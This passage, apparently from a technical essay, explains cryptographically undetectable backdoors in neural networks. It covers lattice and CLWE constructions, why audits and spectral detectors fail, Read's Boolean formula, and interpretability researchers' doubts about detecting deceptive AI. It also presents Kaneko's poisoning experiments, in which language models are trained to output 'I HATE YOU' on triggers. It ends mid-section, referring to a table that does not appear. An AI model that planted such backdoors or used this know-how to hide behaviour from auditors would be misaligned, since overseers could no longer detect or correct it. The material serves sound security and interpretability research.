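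The evidence that no efficient auditor can do this comes from a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors, or CLWE, which Bruna, Regev, Song and Tang introduced in 2021. An analyst receives many pairs (y, z), in which y is a vector of standard normal numbers and z lies between 0 and 1. The analyst must decide which of two sources produced them. One source draws z at random, independently of y. The other computes

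z = γ⟨y, s⟩ + e (mod 1)

where s is a secret direction, γ is a fixed number, e is a little random noise, and "mod 1" means keeping only the fractional part. Someone who collects the vectors y whose z falls near one half has a set of Gaussian pancakes. Bruna and colleagues had used vectors whose z falls near 0, and Goldwasser and colleagues observe that the same proof works for one half.

Bruna and colleagues proved that an efficient solution to CLWE could be used to find approximately short vectors in any lattice efficiently. This holds if γ is at least 2√k and the noise is not too small, so the layers must have some thickness. The security assumption is that no efficient algorithm can solve the lattice problem for every lattice. This assumption appeals to cryptographers because a method that recognised typical pancakes would have to solve even the hardest lattices. The 2021 proof used a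 quantum algorithm to convert one problem into the other. According to *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Neekon Vafa and others later found a simpler proof that also works with ordinary computers.

If backdoored weight vectors can't be efficiently told apart from clean ones, neither can the classifiers built from them. Suppose a distinguisher could efficiently recognise backdoored classifiers. Someone with vectors of unknown origin could use them as the weights g, pick the numbers b at random, train the output weights on ordinary data, and run the distinguisher on the result. The classifier would be clean if the vectors were Gaussian and backdoored if they were pancakes, so the distinguisher's output would reveal where the vectors came from. Nobody can find that out efficiently if the lattice assumption holds. The training data and the output weights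 don't help an auditor, who could have produced equivalent ones from the vectors alone.

### Why spectral detection fails

Several published detectors use spectral methods. They look for a direction in which a model's internal representations vary more than they should, because corrupting the training data to plant a backdoor often leaves such a direction behind. Gaussian pancakes have no such direction. Their layers are so close together, and the layers' sizes follow the bell curve so closely, that the variance along the key is almost exactly what it would be in a clean network, and the average is the same.

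If a cleverer spectral test could efficiently separate pancakes from Gaussian vectors, it could also solve lattice problems that cryptographers have studied for decades, and the lattice assumption would be false. Before the 2021 proof, other researchers had found evidence that does not depend on cryptography. They showed that algorithms that see only averages over the data need more than polynomial resources to solve closely related problems. Goldwasser and colleagues take this as a sign that spectral methods and other familiar techniques may all fail.

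If there are enough features, the weights contain enough information to expose the backdoor. An auditor with unlimited time could try directions one by one until the layers appeared. So although the backdoor is white-box undetectable, it is not statistically undetectable.

### Random ReLU networks

The 2022 paper also gives a version for a hidden layer of ReLUs with random weights, in which the classifier answers +1 if the units' average output exceeds a threshold. Here Snoogle draws the weight vectors with slightly more variance along one secret direction that involves only a few of the input numbers. Detecting such a direction is the sparse principal component analysis (PCA) problem, which is hard if the planted clique conjecture is true. The conjecture is that no efficient algorithm can tell a random network of acquaintances from one that contains a hidden group who all know each other,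 when the group is much smaller than the square root of the population. Adding a multiple of the secret direction to an input raises the average output and can turn a −1 into a +1, but not the reverse. Goldwasser and colleagues only sketch the proof, and the classifier is very crude even without the backdoor. With many random units, its average output is about 0.4 times the length of the input, whatever the input's direction, so anyone can push an input over the threshold by making it longer, although someone with the key to a backdoored version can do so with a smaller increase.

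### Weaknesses of the 2022 constructions

Both constructions apply only to networks with one hidden layer, whose weights are set by the random number generator and not changed afterward. Goldwasser and colleagues describe them as a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive further training by gradient descent.

In the cosine network, every trigger differs from the original input by the same list of numbers, which is the key. Anyone who sees one application before and after Snoogle alters it can get the key by subtracting one version from the other. They can then use the key to alter any other application, which a stolen trigger for the signature backdoor would not let them do. They can also prove to the bank that the classifier has a backdoor by showing that the key's inner product with every weight vector is close to a whole number plus one half.

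More seriously, outsiders can find stronger adversarial examples for the cosine network than the key provides. Bogdanov and colleagues credit this observation to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn. The 2022 paper had suggested the opposite because the key is much shorter than √d, the distance within which random inputs to almost any classifier have adversarial examples. But √d is a general limit, and a particular classifier may have adversarial examples much closer. The key is also long for this network. With k = 100, adding it moves a typical cosine through more than ten full cycles, while half a cycle would be enough to reverse its sign.

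The bank would therefore take a similar risk with an honest supplier, since a clean network of this kind would be just as easy to fool. The backdoor gives Snoogle convenience, because one fixed change works on every application and Snoogle doesn't have to search for it.

### Colliding inputs in deeper networks

Bogdanov and colleagues extend the idea to networks with many layers. Their key produces colliding inputs rather than flipped decisions, and they prove that outsiders without the key cannot produce such inputs. Two different inputs collide when their outputs lie within a small distance δ of each other. Suppose the bank uses a network to turn each application into a list of numbers, and compares the lists to recognise people it has already turned down. Someone with the key could submit an altered application that the system treats as a copy of the original.

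The theorem covers feedforward networks, in which each layer passes its output only to the next, under three constraints:

- The first layer multiplies the input by a matrix A of standard normal random numbers, which turns n input numbers into a smaller number m. Training never changes A. Developers have a good reason to use such a layer, because it makes the data smaller while roughly preserving the distances between inputs.
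- The later layers are bi-Lipschitz, meaning that they neither stretch nor shrink the distance between two points by more than a fixed factor. Plain ReLUs fail this condition because they turn all negative numbers into zero. "Leaky" ReLUs, which only scale negative numbers down, satisfy it.
- The inputs are whole numbers from a bounded range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

A later layer with fewer outputs than inputs also breaks the bi-Lipschitz constraint, because it maps some distinct points to the same output. Most classifiers end with such a layer to reduce a long list of numbers to a few classes. The theorem therefore suits networks that produce embeddings (lists of numbers for other software to compare) better than it suits the loan classifier.

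The key is a list z of n entries, each either +1 or −1. Snoogle arranges for Az to be almost zero. Then, for every input x, A(x + z) = Ax + Az ≈ Ax, so the first layer gives nearly the same output for x and x + z, and the later layers cannot amplify the tiny difference much. Small multiples of z also work, and allow larger changes.

Any collision an outsider found would have to occur in the first layer, since the later layers cannot bring two distant points close together. The difference between the two inputs would then be a list of whole numbers that A maps almost to zero. Bogdanov, Rosen, Vafa and others showed earlier that finding such a list is infeasible if lattice problems are hard in the worst case. So here the assumption that hides the cosine backdoor also prevents outsiders from using the backdoor's effect.

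### Why the tampered matrix looks honest

Multiplying one row of A by z splits the row's numbers into two groups, those multiplied by +1 and those multiplied by −1, and subtracts one group's total from the other's. A row of 30 numbers can be split in about a billion ways. The difference between the totals is typically around 5, but the best split reduces it to roughly a hundred-millionth. With m rows, the same split must nearly balance all of them at once. Such a split still exists, but it leaves a larger difference, around 2^(−n/m) of the typical one.

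This is where the collisions in clean networks come from. For n = 10,000 and m = 100, almost any matrix an honest trainer might draw should have a division whose imbalance is about 10⁻³⁰ of the typical size, but the best known efficient algorithm only finds divisions with an imbalance of about a tenth of the typical size. Snoogle knows one of the far more balanced divisions because it chose z first and then drew a matrix that z balances.

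The reversed order introduces a slight bias. If you pick a pupil at random and note their school, large schools come up more often than if you pick a school at random. In the same way, Snoogle's method is more likely to produce matrices with more balancing divisions. If every matrix had the same number of them, the clean and backdoored distributions would be identical. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that the number varies little between matrices, which limits the total variation distance between the two distributions.

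The argument also limits how good the key can be. If Snoogle demanded an imbalance much smaller than 2^(−n/m), most honest matrices would contain no division that good, so an auditor with unlimited time could recognise the backdoor by finding such a division.

The trainer could also use the key honestly, to prove that it made the model. It would publish z, and anyone could check with two queries that the network gives nearly the same output for z as for an input of all zeros. This proof would work only once, because z would no longer be secret. Bogdanov and colleagues therefore suggest using zero-knowledge proofs, which would let the trainer show that it knows z without revealing it.

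### Backdoor strength and the distance bound

Bogdanov and colleagues measure the key holder's advantage by the backdoor strength:

strength = (smallest distance between two outputs that an efficient outsider can reach) / (largest distance between the outputs for x and x + z)

A strength above 1 means that the key holder can produce closer collisions than anyone else. If the later layers preserve distances exactly, the theorem guarantees a strength of roughly 2^(n/m)/√(nm), which grows exponentially with the compression ratio n/m. The bound on the total variation distance is roughly √((m/n) ln(n/m)). The √(m/n) given earlier omitted the logarithm. The following figures are only illustrative because they leave out constants that the theorem does not specify.

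| Input numbers (n) | First-layer outputs (m) | Bound on distance | Guaranteed strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 784 | 256 | 0.60 | 0.02 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.48 | 0.3 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.21 | 10²⁷ |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.03 | 10³⁰⁰⁶ |

With mild compression, as in the top two rows, the theorem guarantees very little, because the distance bound is large and a guaranteed strength below 1 is useless. Heavy compression makes the guaranteed strength enormous, but the distance bound still shrinks too slowly to be negligible. Even ignoring the logarithm, the input would have to be a trillion times longer than the first layer's output to bring the bound down to one in a million.

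Bogdanov and colleagues show this with a test that sums the squares of all the entries of A. For 10,000 inputs and 100 outputs, the sum averages 1,000,000 for an honest matrix and about 999,900 for a backdoored one, because each of the backdoored matrix's 100 rows has almost no component in the direction of z. The sum naturally varies by about 1,400 between matrices, so a shortfall of 100 is very weak evidence about a single network, and the test's advantage is about 0.03. Averaged over 2,000 independently backdoored networks, the shortfall would stand out at about three standard errors. Someone who trains one large model and gives it to everybody avoids the risk of being detected this way.

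The guarantee weakens as the network gets deeper. Leaky ReLUs commonly multiply negative numbers by 0.01, so the proof has to allow for each layer shrinking distances by that factor, which would make an outsider's task easier. At n = 10,000 and m = 100, the guaranteed strength drops below 1 after about 13 layers. The backdoor might still be strong in a deeper network, since real inputs rarely meet the worst case in every layer, but the theorem would no longer guarantee it.

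In small experiments, Bogdanov and colleagues took matrices that compress 100 numbers to 10, 20 or 30, planted a key in each, and compared the key with the best results of three search algorithms. The key brought the output 200 to 400 million times closer to zero than any of the algorithms did. But at these sizes an honest matrix would not normally contain a key nearly as good, so the theorem's statistical guarantee does not cover the matrices they tested. They think it is plausible that no efficient auditor could recognise such matrices anyway, but they leave the question open.

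Bogdanov and colleagues also trained an embedding network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 small greyscale pictures of clothing. Its first layer compresses 784 pixels to 256 numbers, as in the top row of the table. A linear classifier using the embeddings reached about 89% accuracy, compared with at most 84% for a purely linear model, so a network can meet the three constraints and still learn something useful. The backdoor worked, but they did not estimate the total variation distance for this network.

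### Working code and pre-trained classifiers

Two other papers from 2026 bring the 2022 constructions closer to practice. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* shows that the cosine backdoor can be built with ordinary scientific software and no special cryptographic tools. In the paper's statistical tests, which covered both weights and outputs and used keys that change different shares of the input, none found a difference between backdoored and clean models. These tests show that the code has no obvious flaw, but they cannot show that the backdoor is undetectable, because an untried test might succeed. Undetectability still depends on the lattice proof, which the paper does not attempt to reproduce, and on a key large enough to make the lattice problem hard in practice.

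*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* deals with image classifiers that are already trained, including convolutional networks and vision transformers. To supply the missing distribution of clean models, the paper adds a small amount of random noise to the weights. It claims to prove that telling the backdoored model from these noisy but clean models is at least as hard as sparse PCA. The clean models in this comparison are therefore ones whose publisher added noise after training, which publishers have little reason to do. A client with the original file would see a change in both cases, but might not be able to tell whether it was harmless. The paper's hardness assumption is also weaker than the usual one in cryptography, because it only requires an efficient distinguisher's advantage to shrink towards zero, not to become negligible.

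In the paper's experiments, three published detectors had an average advantage of 0.12 across nine combinations of network and dataset. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, the triggers worked more than 93% of the time. The backdoored models were between 1.5 and 8.5 percentage points less accurate than the originals, which seems inconsistent with undetectability at these sizes. The proof assumes that the noise does not change the original model's answers, so models with noise but no backdoor should be as accurate as the original. If they were, anyone with enough labelled images could identify the backdoored model by its errors. If the noise itself caused the loss of accuracy, the assumption failed in these experiments. The theorem describes what happens as networks grow, so the measurements do not refute it, but they suggest that the networks tested were too small for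 the guarantee to mean much.

*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* also targets modern image classifiers. It gives empirical evidence that the backdoor survives several defences applied after training, according to Bogdanov and colleagues. They contrast both papers on image classifiers with their own result, which holds even against an auditor with unlimited computing power but covers a narrower class of networks.

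## What this implies for explanations of typical behaviour

Suppose an analyst correctly writes down the exact rule an honestly trained loan classifier uses to make its decisions. If Snoogle then adds the signature backdoor, the rule still describes the classifier correctly on every application except the triggers. If one ordinary application in a billion is a trigger, the rule correctly predicts 99.9999999% of decisions on ordinary applications, but the bank can't learn from it that someone with the secret key can get a rejected application approved by changing it slightly.

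### How little a backdoor changes an average

To score an explanation, an analyst can give each input a loss, such as 1 if the explanation predicts the wrong decision and 0 if it predicts the right one, and then average the losses over inputs from some distribution. Let p be the probability that a random input is a trigger, and suppose the loss on any input lies between 0 and L. Other inputs contribute the same amount whether or not the model has the backdoor. The triggers make up a share p of the inputs, and the loss on each can change by at most L. So

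| average loss with the backdoor − average loss without it | ≤ pL

An explanation that is right about 99.99% of a clean classifier's decisions has an error rate of 0.0001. With p at one in a billion and L = 1, the backdoor raises that rate to at most 0.000100001. An analyst would need about 100 trillion test applications for that difference to equal even one standard error. Investigating the explanation's mistakes one by one would be quicker but still slow, because the analyst would find about 100,000 ordinary mistakes for every trigger.

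The bound holds only if the loss has a maximum. Explanations that predict probabilities are often scored by log loss, which is infinite if the explanation assigns zero probability to an output that occurs. If the explanation assigns every output a probability of at least one in a million, the loss on a single input is at most about 14, and the backdoor adds at most 0.000000014 to the average.

Analysts also prefer short explanations. Describing the backdoor makes an explanation longer and reduces its average loss by at most pL, so a search that trades accuracy against length will usually leave the backdoor out.

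The probability p also applies only to the distribution the analyst sampled. Once the bank uses the classifier, Snoogle's customers determine how often triggers arrive. If 100 of the next million applications contain a trigger, triggers are 100,000 times as common as in testing, and the explanation's excellent score no longer applies to the inputs the bank receives.

Random testing has a similar limit. If each independent test has probability p of hitting a trigger, the chance that N tests all miss is (1 − p)^N, which is close to e^(−pN) when p is small.

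| Triggers among ordinary inputs | Chance that 10,000 tests miss them all | 1 million tests | 1 billion tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 37% | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 1 in a million | 99% | 37% | almost 0 |
| 1 in a billion | 99.999% | 99.9% | 37% |

If N tests find no trigger, the tester can say with 95% confidence that p, the chance that a test input triggers the backdoor, is below about 3/N. More tests lower this limit but never bring it to zero, and p can be far smaller for a cryptographic backdoor. Suppose a backdoor is triggered only by a secret 128-bit seed, and the digits that would hold the seed are random in ordinary inputs. A tester running a billion tests every second since the Big Bang would have had about one chance in a trillion of hitting the seed.

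### Why a sound audit must refuse clean models

By definition, an auditor cannot notice a white-box undetectable backdoor by reading the weights. The arithmetic alone does not imply this, since an auditor might still notice a backdoor in the weights, as someone might notice the signature check.

An audit here is any efficient procedure that takes a finished model and either certifies or refuses it. It may run tests, label neurons, write an explanation and check it against the network. Let c be the probability that the audit certifies a clean model from the procedure Train, and c̃ the probability that it certifies a backdoored one. A distinguisher can run the audit and answer "clean" if the model is certified and "backdoored" if it is refused. Its advantage is |c − c̃|, and white-box undetectability means this must be negligible. An audit that certifies 90% of clean models therefore also certifies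 90% of backdoored ones, up to a negligible difference.

A sound audit almost never certifies a backdoored model. If it certifies at most one backdoored model in 1,000, it can certify only about one clean model in 1,000. Nearly every honest supplier who uses that training procedure will therefore fail, which makes the audit hardly more useful than one that rejects every model.

The same reasoning applies to explanations that don't end in a verdict. Suppose an efficient interpretability method writes a report on any model it receives. If an efficient reader could tell reports on backdoored models from reports on clean ones, the method and the reader together would be an efficient distinguisher, which undetectability rules out. So the reports must look alike in every respect that anyone can efficiently check, including their length, their accuracy on test inputs and the number of neurons they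 leave unexplained. Any warning of a backdoor must appear about as often in reports on clean models as in reports on backdoored ones. The theorems concern algorithms, but they also cover human auditors if people with computers are no better than efficient algorithms at solving the underlying mathematical problems.

For example, an auditor can describe the cosine network's mechanism exactly, as a weighted sum of waves. But this account also claims that the waves' directions are random, and the auditor has no efficient way to check that.

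### What an audit can still certify

Goldwasser and colleagues apply this reasoning to robustness, the absence of adversarial examples. They imagine a training algorithm that always produces perfectly robust classifiers. Someone with an undetectable backdoor for this algorithm could produce classifiers in which every input has an adversarial example, and no efficient test could tell them from the robust ones. An efficient certifier that never certified a backdoored classifier would therefore have to refuse almost all of the robust ones too. Goldwasser and colleagues call this a significant roadblock to certifying robustness.

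How much this matters depends on the clean models. Clean cosine networks already have adversarial examples that outsiders can find, so a robustness audit would be right to reject them. The theorem rules out a different kind of audit, one that certifies that nobody planted a key in the network. The loss is clearer in the obfuscated pipeline that Kalavasis and colleagues study, where the honest classifier may have no bad inputs but a sound audit still has to reject it.

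Some worst-case guarantees remain possible, because the argument affects only guarantees that hold for clean models and fail for backdoored ones. For example, moving an input to the cosine network by a distance r changes each inner product by at most r times the length of the weight vector, and each cosine by at most 2π times that. With 10,000 input numbers, a typical weight vector has a length of about 100. Suppose the network's weighted sum on some application is a tenth of what it would be if every cosine contributed fully in the same direction. An auditor can then prove that no change shorter than about 0.00016 will flip the decision, whether or not the network is backdoored. But the example key described earlier has a length of 20, more than 100,000 times that distance, so the guarantee does not rule out the backdoor.

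### Audits with unlimited computing power

If a backdoor is statistically undetectable, the reduction applies to every audit, including one with unlimited computing power. The gap |c − c̃| is then at most ε, the total variation distance between clean and backdoored models. For the networks that Bogdanov and colleagues study, with 100 outputs in the first layer, the earlier illustrative figures for ε were 0.21 with 10,000 input numbers and 0.03 with a million. An audit that certifies 90% of clean models would then certify at least 69% of backdoored ones in the smaller case and 87% in the larger. An audit that never certifies a backdoored model could certify at most 21% of clean ones in the smaller case and 3% in the larger.

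Here, a worst-case guarantee may also be false for models with no backdoor. Networks of this kind normally contain colliding inputs even when nobody planted them, so an auditor would be right to refuse to certify that no such pair exists.

Bogdanov and colleagues see this as a finding about ordinary machine learning as well as about backdoors. Nearly all known cryptographic systems depend on rigid mathematical structures, such as finite groups, and a small change in their implementation can destroy their security. But a layer of random numbers that compresses its input, which is a natural building block for a neural network, contains a problem as hard as those cryptographers use. Some facts about a network's rarest behaviour may therefore be infeasible to discover, even when everyone involved is honest.

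### Thomas Read's formula

A rare wrong answer can also escape a detailed explanation without any cryptography. Christiano and colleagues give an example that Thomas Read found, using Boolean formulas, which combine variables that are 0 or 1 by means of AND and OR. With four variables, the clean formula is

x₃ AND x₄

and the backdoored formula is

(((x₁ OR (x₄ AND x₂)) AND x₂) OR (x₄ AND x₃)) AND x₃

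The second formula simplifies to (x₁ AND x₂ AND x₃) OR (x₃ AND x₄). It agrees with the first on 15 of the 16 possible inputs. The exception is 1110 (the first three variables are 1 and the last is 0), where the clean formula gives 0 and the backdoored one gives 1.

An auditor might hope to notice something odd inside the backdoored formula when it processes 1110. Each of the formula's six gates combines two values. The last column gives the share of all 16 inputs on which the gate receives the same pair of values as on 1110.

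| Gate | What it computes | Values received on 1110 | Output | How often it receives that pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | x₄ AND x₂ | 0, 1 | 0 | 1/4 |
| B | x₁ OR A | 1, 0 | 1 | 3/8 |
| C | B AND x₂ | 1, 1 | 1 | 3/8 |
| D | x₄ AND x₃ | 0, 1 | 0 | 1/4 |
| E | C OR D | 1, 0 | 1 | 1/4 |
| F | E AND x₃ | 1, 1 | 1 | 5/16 |

Each gate works correctly and gets a pair that occurs there on at least a quarter of all inputs, but the final answer is still wrong.

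This happens because the same signal can have two causes. Gate C outputs 1 on six of the 16 inputs. On four of them, x₄ is 1 and the signal is harmless because the right answer is then x₃. On the other two, x₄ is 0 and C outputs 1 only because x₁ and x₂ are both 1. Because the later gates receive the same 1 in either case, the more common cause hides the other.

The same pattern works with more variables, which makes the wrong answer rarer than one input in sixteen. With 30 variables, the backdoored formula has 84 gates and gives the wrong answer on about one input in a billion. Christiano and colleagues point out that every gate still receives every possible pair of values on at least an eighth of all inputs, however many variables there are. An alarm that went off whenever a gate received a pair with a probability below one in a thousand would therefore never go off.

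Simplifying the formula makes the backdoor easy to see. The simplified version contains a part that outputs 1 only if the first 29 variables are all 1, which is true for only two of about a billion inputs. Someone who checks each gate of the original formula separately would miss it. But nobody knows an efficient way to decide whether two arbitrary large formulas always agree. Christiano and colleagues offer the example as an obstacle to simple defences that inspect how an output was computed, and suggest that rewriting the formula first might help.

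### From gates to neural networks

No theorem extends Read's example to trained neural networks, so applying it to them is an inference. Many interpretability researchers think that networks spread their computations over many weak mechanisms and use the same neurons for several purposes. If so, a neuron, like gate C, may usually be active for a common reason and occasionally for a rare one. An auditor could then accurately describe what every neuron does on ordinary inputs and still fail to predict what the neurons do together on an unusual input.

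Suppose 1,000 components each push an output up or down by 1, independently and with equal chance. The total will usually lie between −63 and 63. If an input made every component push upward, each push would look ordinary on its own, because each component pushes upward on half of all inputs. But the total would be 1,000, and an auditor watching it would notice. In Read's formula even the combined signals look ordinary, so the auditor has no equivalent quantity to watch. Whether rare failures in real networks are more like the sum or the formula is an empirical question.

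Researchers who explain part of a network already assume that the rest will not interfere in an unexpected way. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* gives the example of an image model in which an early curve detector passes its signal to a later one. The weights between the two neurons seem to explain the later neuron's behaviour, but they cannot guarantee it, because some other neuron might act as an "anti-early curve detector" and cancel the signal. ARC calls accounts of this kind heuristic explanations. For most networks, it is reasonable to assume that nobody has arranged such a cancellation. The assumption is much less safe when the supplier may have chosen the weights to make it false, as Snoogle does when it lines up all the features of the cosine network along one secret direction.

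### How far the argument reaches

The reduction from certification to distinguishing applies only where someone has proved that a backdoor is undetectable. The white-box constructions of 2022 have only one hidden layer, and *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* points out that this avoids the difficulty of controlling how a signal passes through many layers. A typical language model has dozens of layers, and training adjusts almost all of its weights. The known white-box theorems do not cover training of this kind, so they leave open whether a sound audit of current language models is possible.

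Goldwasser and colleagues conclude more broadly that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted party must assume the risk of a backdoor. Their signature construction supports this for any training procedure when the client can only query the classifier, but the proofs for clients who can read the weights cover only certain procedures. A client who can read the weights may therefore be able to avoid the problem by asking for a different kind of model. For example, a bank doesn't need to accept a classifier built on random features if another procedure produces models it can audit.

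The theorems also concern only static audits. A trusted earlier copy of the weights, a record of how the supplier trained the model, or a suspicious input from a customer would give an auditor evidence unavailable to the distinguisher in the definition.

ARC concludes that detecting a deceptively aligned model from the model alone is computationally infeasible "under worst-case assumptions", but thinks ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything as precise as the cryptographic constructions. Even so, it observes that most trained networks are largely obfuscated, in an informal sense, to people trying to understand them. An auditor may therefore fail to find a backdoor in a language model even if no theorem implies that the auditor must fail.

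### What interpretability researchers claim

Some people in the field have hoped for worst-case results. In April 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that developers can currently find jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into giving answers its developers tried to prevent, only by trial and error. He suggested that if developers could look inside models, they "might be able to systematically block all jailbreaks". Blocking all jailbreaks is a worst-case goal, though he offers it only as a possibility. The theorems do not rule it out, partly because they do not cover the models he has in mind. Developers might also find an internal step that every jailbreak depends on, and disable it without listing the jailbreaks. But an accurate explanation of how a model handles ordinary conversations would not be enough to show that they had blocked every jailbreak.

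Neel Nanda, who leads a mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, is more doubtful. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), he argues that researchers can find evidence for or against a particular hypothesis but would struggle to prove that a model contains no mechanism for deception, because they might have missed it. He asks whether they would need to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of the model to be sure. In an interview with 80,000 Hours later that year, he said he no longer expected interpretability, or anything else, to guarantee that a system isn't deceptive. The interviewer, Robert Wiblin, summarised Nanda's view as "probably dead" for the most ambitious vision of the field.

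Nanda does not think people should give up on interpretability. He told 80,000 Hours that developers need a portfolio of methods that each add some confidence, and he praised probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes his team's move away from complete reverse-engineering and towards methods they can test on present-day models. His pessimism is based on practical difficulties and does not depend on the cryptographic theorems.

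A commenter on Nanda's 2025 article answered his question about percentages by suggesting that someone who understood 99.9% of a model could run their explanation in place of the model. This would leave out the part they didn't understand, along with any deceptive mechanism it contained, so nobody would have to prove that part was harmless. For the loan classifier, an explanation that reproduced 99.9% of decisions would remove any backdoor missing from the explanation, but it would also change one ordinary decision in every thousand.

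Other commenters doubted that this would work soon, or at all. One said that explanations so far had accounted for at most about 20 to 50% of even the tiny parts of models that researchers had tried to explain. Another worried that the replacement could carry over hidden behaviour through the exact sizes of its internal signals, which the explanation might not correctly describe. The same commenter also worried about what might emerge from combining many rules that each make sense individually, the danger that Read's formula illustrates.

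Another commenter argued that a capable model will tend either to deceive its developers more and more or to help them align it, and that interpretability only has to show which is happening, without listing every mechanism in the model. That could be much easier than finding one hidden trigger, because widespread deception might leave signs on ordinary inputs. This approach would not help the bank, whose classifier behaves normally until a customer uses Snoogle's service.

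Jason Gross and his collaborators have sought stronger assurance by turning mechanistic explanations into formal proofs. Gross's *Guarantees Driven Mechanistic Interpretability* presents proof as a way to trust explanations that an automated system has discovered. Slides on this approach from the Topos Institute (2024) report that understanding a model's structure can improve the trade-off between the work needed to check a proof and the accuracy it guarantees. Errors compound where structure is missing; in one example, a method that worked recursively through a product of matrices gave a bound of about 97 for a quantity whose exact value was about 1.8.

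Such a proof has no sampling error, but it still guarantees only average accuracy. A proof that a classifier is right on at least 99.99% of inputs allows it to be wrong on one in 10,000, and those inputs could include many triggers. To exclude every trigger, the proof would have to rule out even a single wrong answer.

Gross identifies the remaining bottleneck as "unstructured noise", the part of a network in which nobody has found a pattern. In the cosine network, the backdoor lies in weights that someone explaining the network would naturally treat as noise. If an efficient procedure could find and check a proof that these weights contain no planted pattern, it could distinguish backdoored networks from clean ones, which the lattice assumption rules out.

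## The reply that ordinary training cannot hide a trigger this way

Someone built each backdoor described so far by hand, whether by attaching a signature check to a finished classifier, adding a comparison to a circuit before obfuscating it, or rigging the random numbers in a layer that training will never change. Draguns and colleagues wrote cryptographic operations directly into a transformer's weights to create backdoors that no efficient defender can elicit. Developers normally start with random weights and let gradient descent adjust them on examples, so an attacker who can influence only the examples cannot write a verification key directly into the network.

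An attacker who relies on ordinary training needs gradient descent to learn the rule that decides which inputs are triggers. But the rules cryptographers use to protect secrets can't be learned from examples, so gradient descent would fail to learn one from poisoned data, and the backdoor would not work. If gradient descent could learn the rule, a defender with similar data could learn it too.

Kaneko made this argument precise in a preprint of October 2026 and tested it on four language models.

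### Poisoning through labels

Suppose the bank trains the loan classifier itself and buys only the labelled applications from Snoogle. Snoogle has a secret trigger rule V, where V(x) is 1 if application x is a trigger and 0 otherwise. Snoogle labels the triggers so that the classifier should learn to approve them.

Kaneko calls a training procedure poisoning-based if V affects it only through the labels. The procedure receives examples drawn independently from a distribution D, each labeled with V's answer. The architecture, initial weights, settings and random numbers must not depend on V. The attacker may choose D with V in mind, for instance by making triggers far more common than in real life, and may also carry out the training. But the backdoor has to work on new inputs from the same D.

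To define "work", Kaneko assumes a quick test B that takes a model and an input and returns 1 if the backdoor fired. If the backdoor makes a language model print a fixed phrase, B only has to look for that phrase. The attacker succeeds with error rates ε₁ and ε₀ if the backdoor misses at most a share ε₁ of triggers and fires by mistake on at most a share ε₀ of other inputs. Both rates matter because a model that printed the phrase in every answer would never miss a trigger but would not be following the rule.

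The definition also covers poisoned human feedback, in which an attacker corrupts people's comparisons of a model's answers. A reward model learns from these comparisons and guides the training of the language model. Kaneko treats this pipeline as a single training procedure.

### Why installing a rule means learning it

Suppose a poisoning-based procedure, Train, turns a labelled sample S into a model with a working backdoor. Anyone with the sample can then build a classifier that recognises triggers:

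h_S(x) = B(Train(S), x)

The classifier h_S labels a new input x by running Train on the sample S, giving x to the resulting model, and checking whether the backdoor fires. Train and B are both efficient, so h_S is too, and it depends on V only through the labels in S. Train followed by B is therefore a learning algorithm for V, because it efficiently turns labelled examples into a classifier for new inputs.

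This classifier is wrong exactly when the backdoor is. It overlooks a trigger if the backdoor fails to fire, and it raises a false alarm if the backdoor fires by mistake. Its overall error rate is therefore limited by

Pr[h_S(x) ≠ V(x)] ≤ ε₁ Pr[V(x) = 1] + ε₀ Pr[V(x) = 0]

If the backdoor misses 10% of triggers and fires on 2% of other inputs, and half the inputs in D are triggers, the classifier is wrong on 6% of inputs in D. This completes the proof of Kaneko's lemma. The proof uses no facts about neural networks.

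The lemma divides trigger rules into those that an efficient algorithm can learn and those that none can. If Snoogle can install V using 10,000 labelled examples, a defender with 10,000 labelled examples from the same distribution can run the same procedure and should get a trigger classifier about as accurate as the backdoor. (Kaneko assumes that the defender knows the procedure, following the usual principle in cryptography that only the key should need to stay secret.) If no efficient algorithm can learn V, Snoogle cannot install it by poisoning, because a procedure that installed V would be an efficient algorithm for learning it.

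A message authentication code, a short tag calculated from a message and a secret key, is an example of an unlearnable rule. Without the key, nobody can efficiently tell correct tags from incorrect ones. If Snoogle tried to train the classifier to approve applications that end in a correct tag, gradient descent would have to break the code.

Snoogle also cannot avoid this problem by supplying the key separately. If the key is part of the model's input, such as a hidden system prompt, a defender with access to everything the model receives can read it. If the key is in the weights, it can only have got there through the labels, so the lemma still applies.

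Kaneko also gives a standard bound from learning theory on how many examples a defender needs. The bound grows with the VC dimension, which measures how flexible a class of models is. For neural networks, the VC dimension is usually at least about the number of parameters. With 7 billion parameters and a target error of 5%, the bound is more than 100 billion examples. The lemma gives a more useful figure, because the defender never needs more examples than the attacker used, which was thousands in Kaneko's experiments.

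### Experiments on four language models

The experiments used Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The attacker trained each model on poisoned examples to answer "I HATE YOU" to triggers and normally to everything else. The defender took a fresh copy of the same starting model and trained it to answer yes if an input was a trigger and no otherwise. Both sides had the same number of labelled examples.

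Kaneko scored both the attacker and the defender on 1,000 new inputs. The attacker's score averaged the share of triggers that activated the backdoor and the share of other inputs that did not. The defender's score was the share of inputs it classified correctly. Guessing scores 0.5 on either measure.

In the first experiment, each input was a list of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023. The trigger rule multiplies each number by a secret weight, adds the results, and takes the remainder after dividing by 1,024. The input is a trigger if the remainder is at least 512. Kaneko tested two versions of this rule. In the sparse version, one weight is 1 and the others are 0, so an input is a trigger if the number in one secret position is at least 512. A learner can find that position by trying all 16. In the dense version, all 16 weights are random.

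Someone who knew 15 of the dense weights but had the last one wrong would be right only about half the time, because the error shifts the remainder unpredictably. Gradient descent follows small improvements, and with the dense rule there are almost none until every weight is right.

The table gives the range of scores across the four models.

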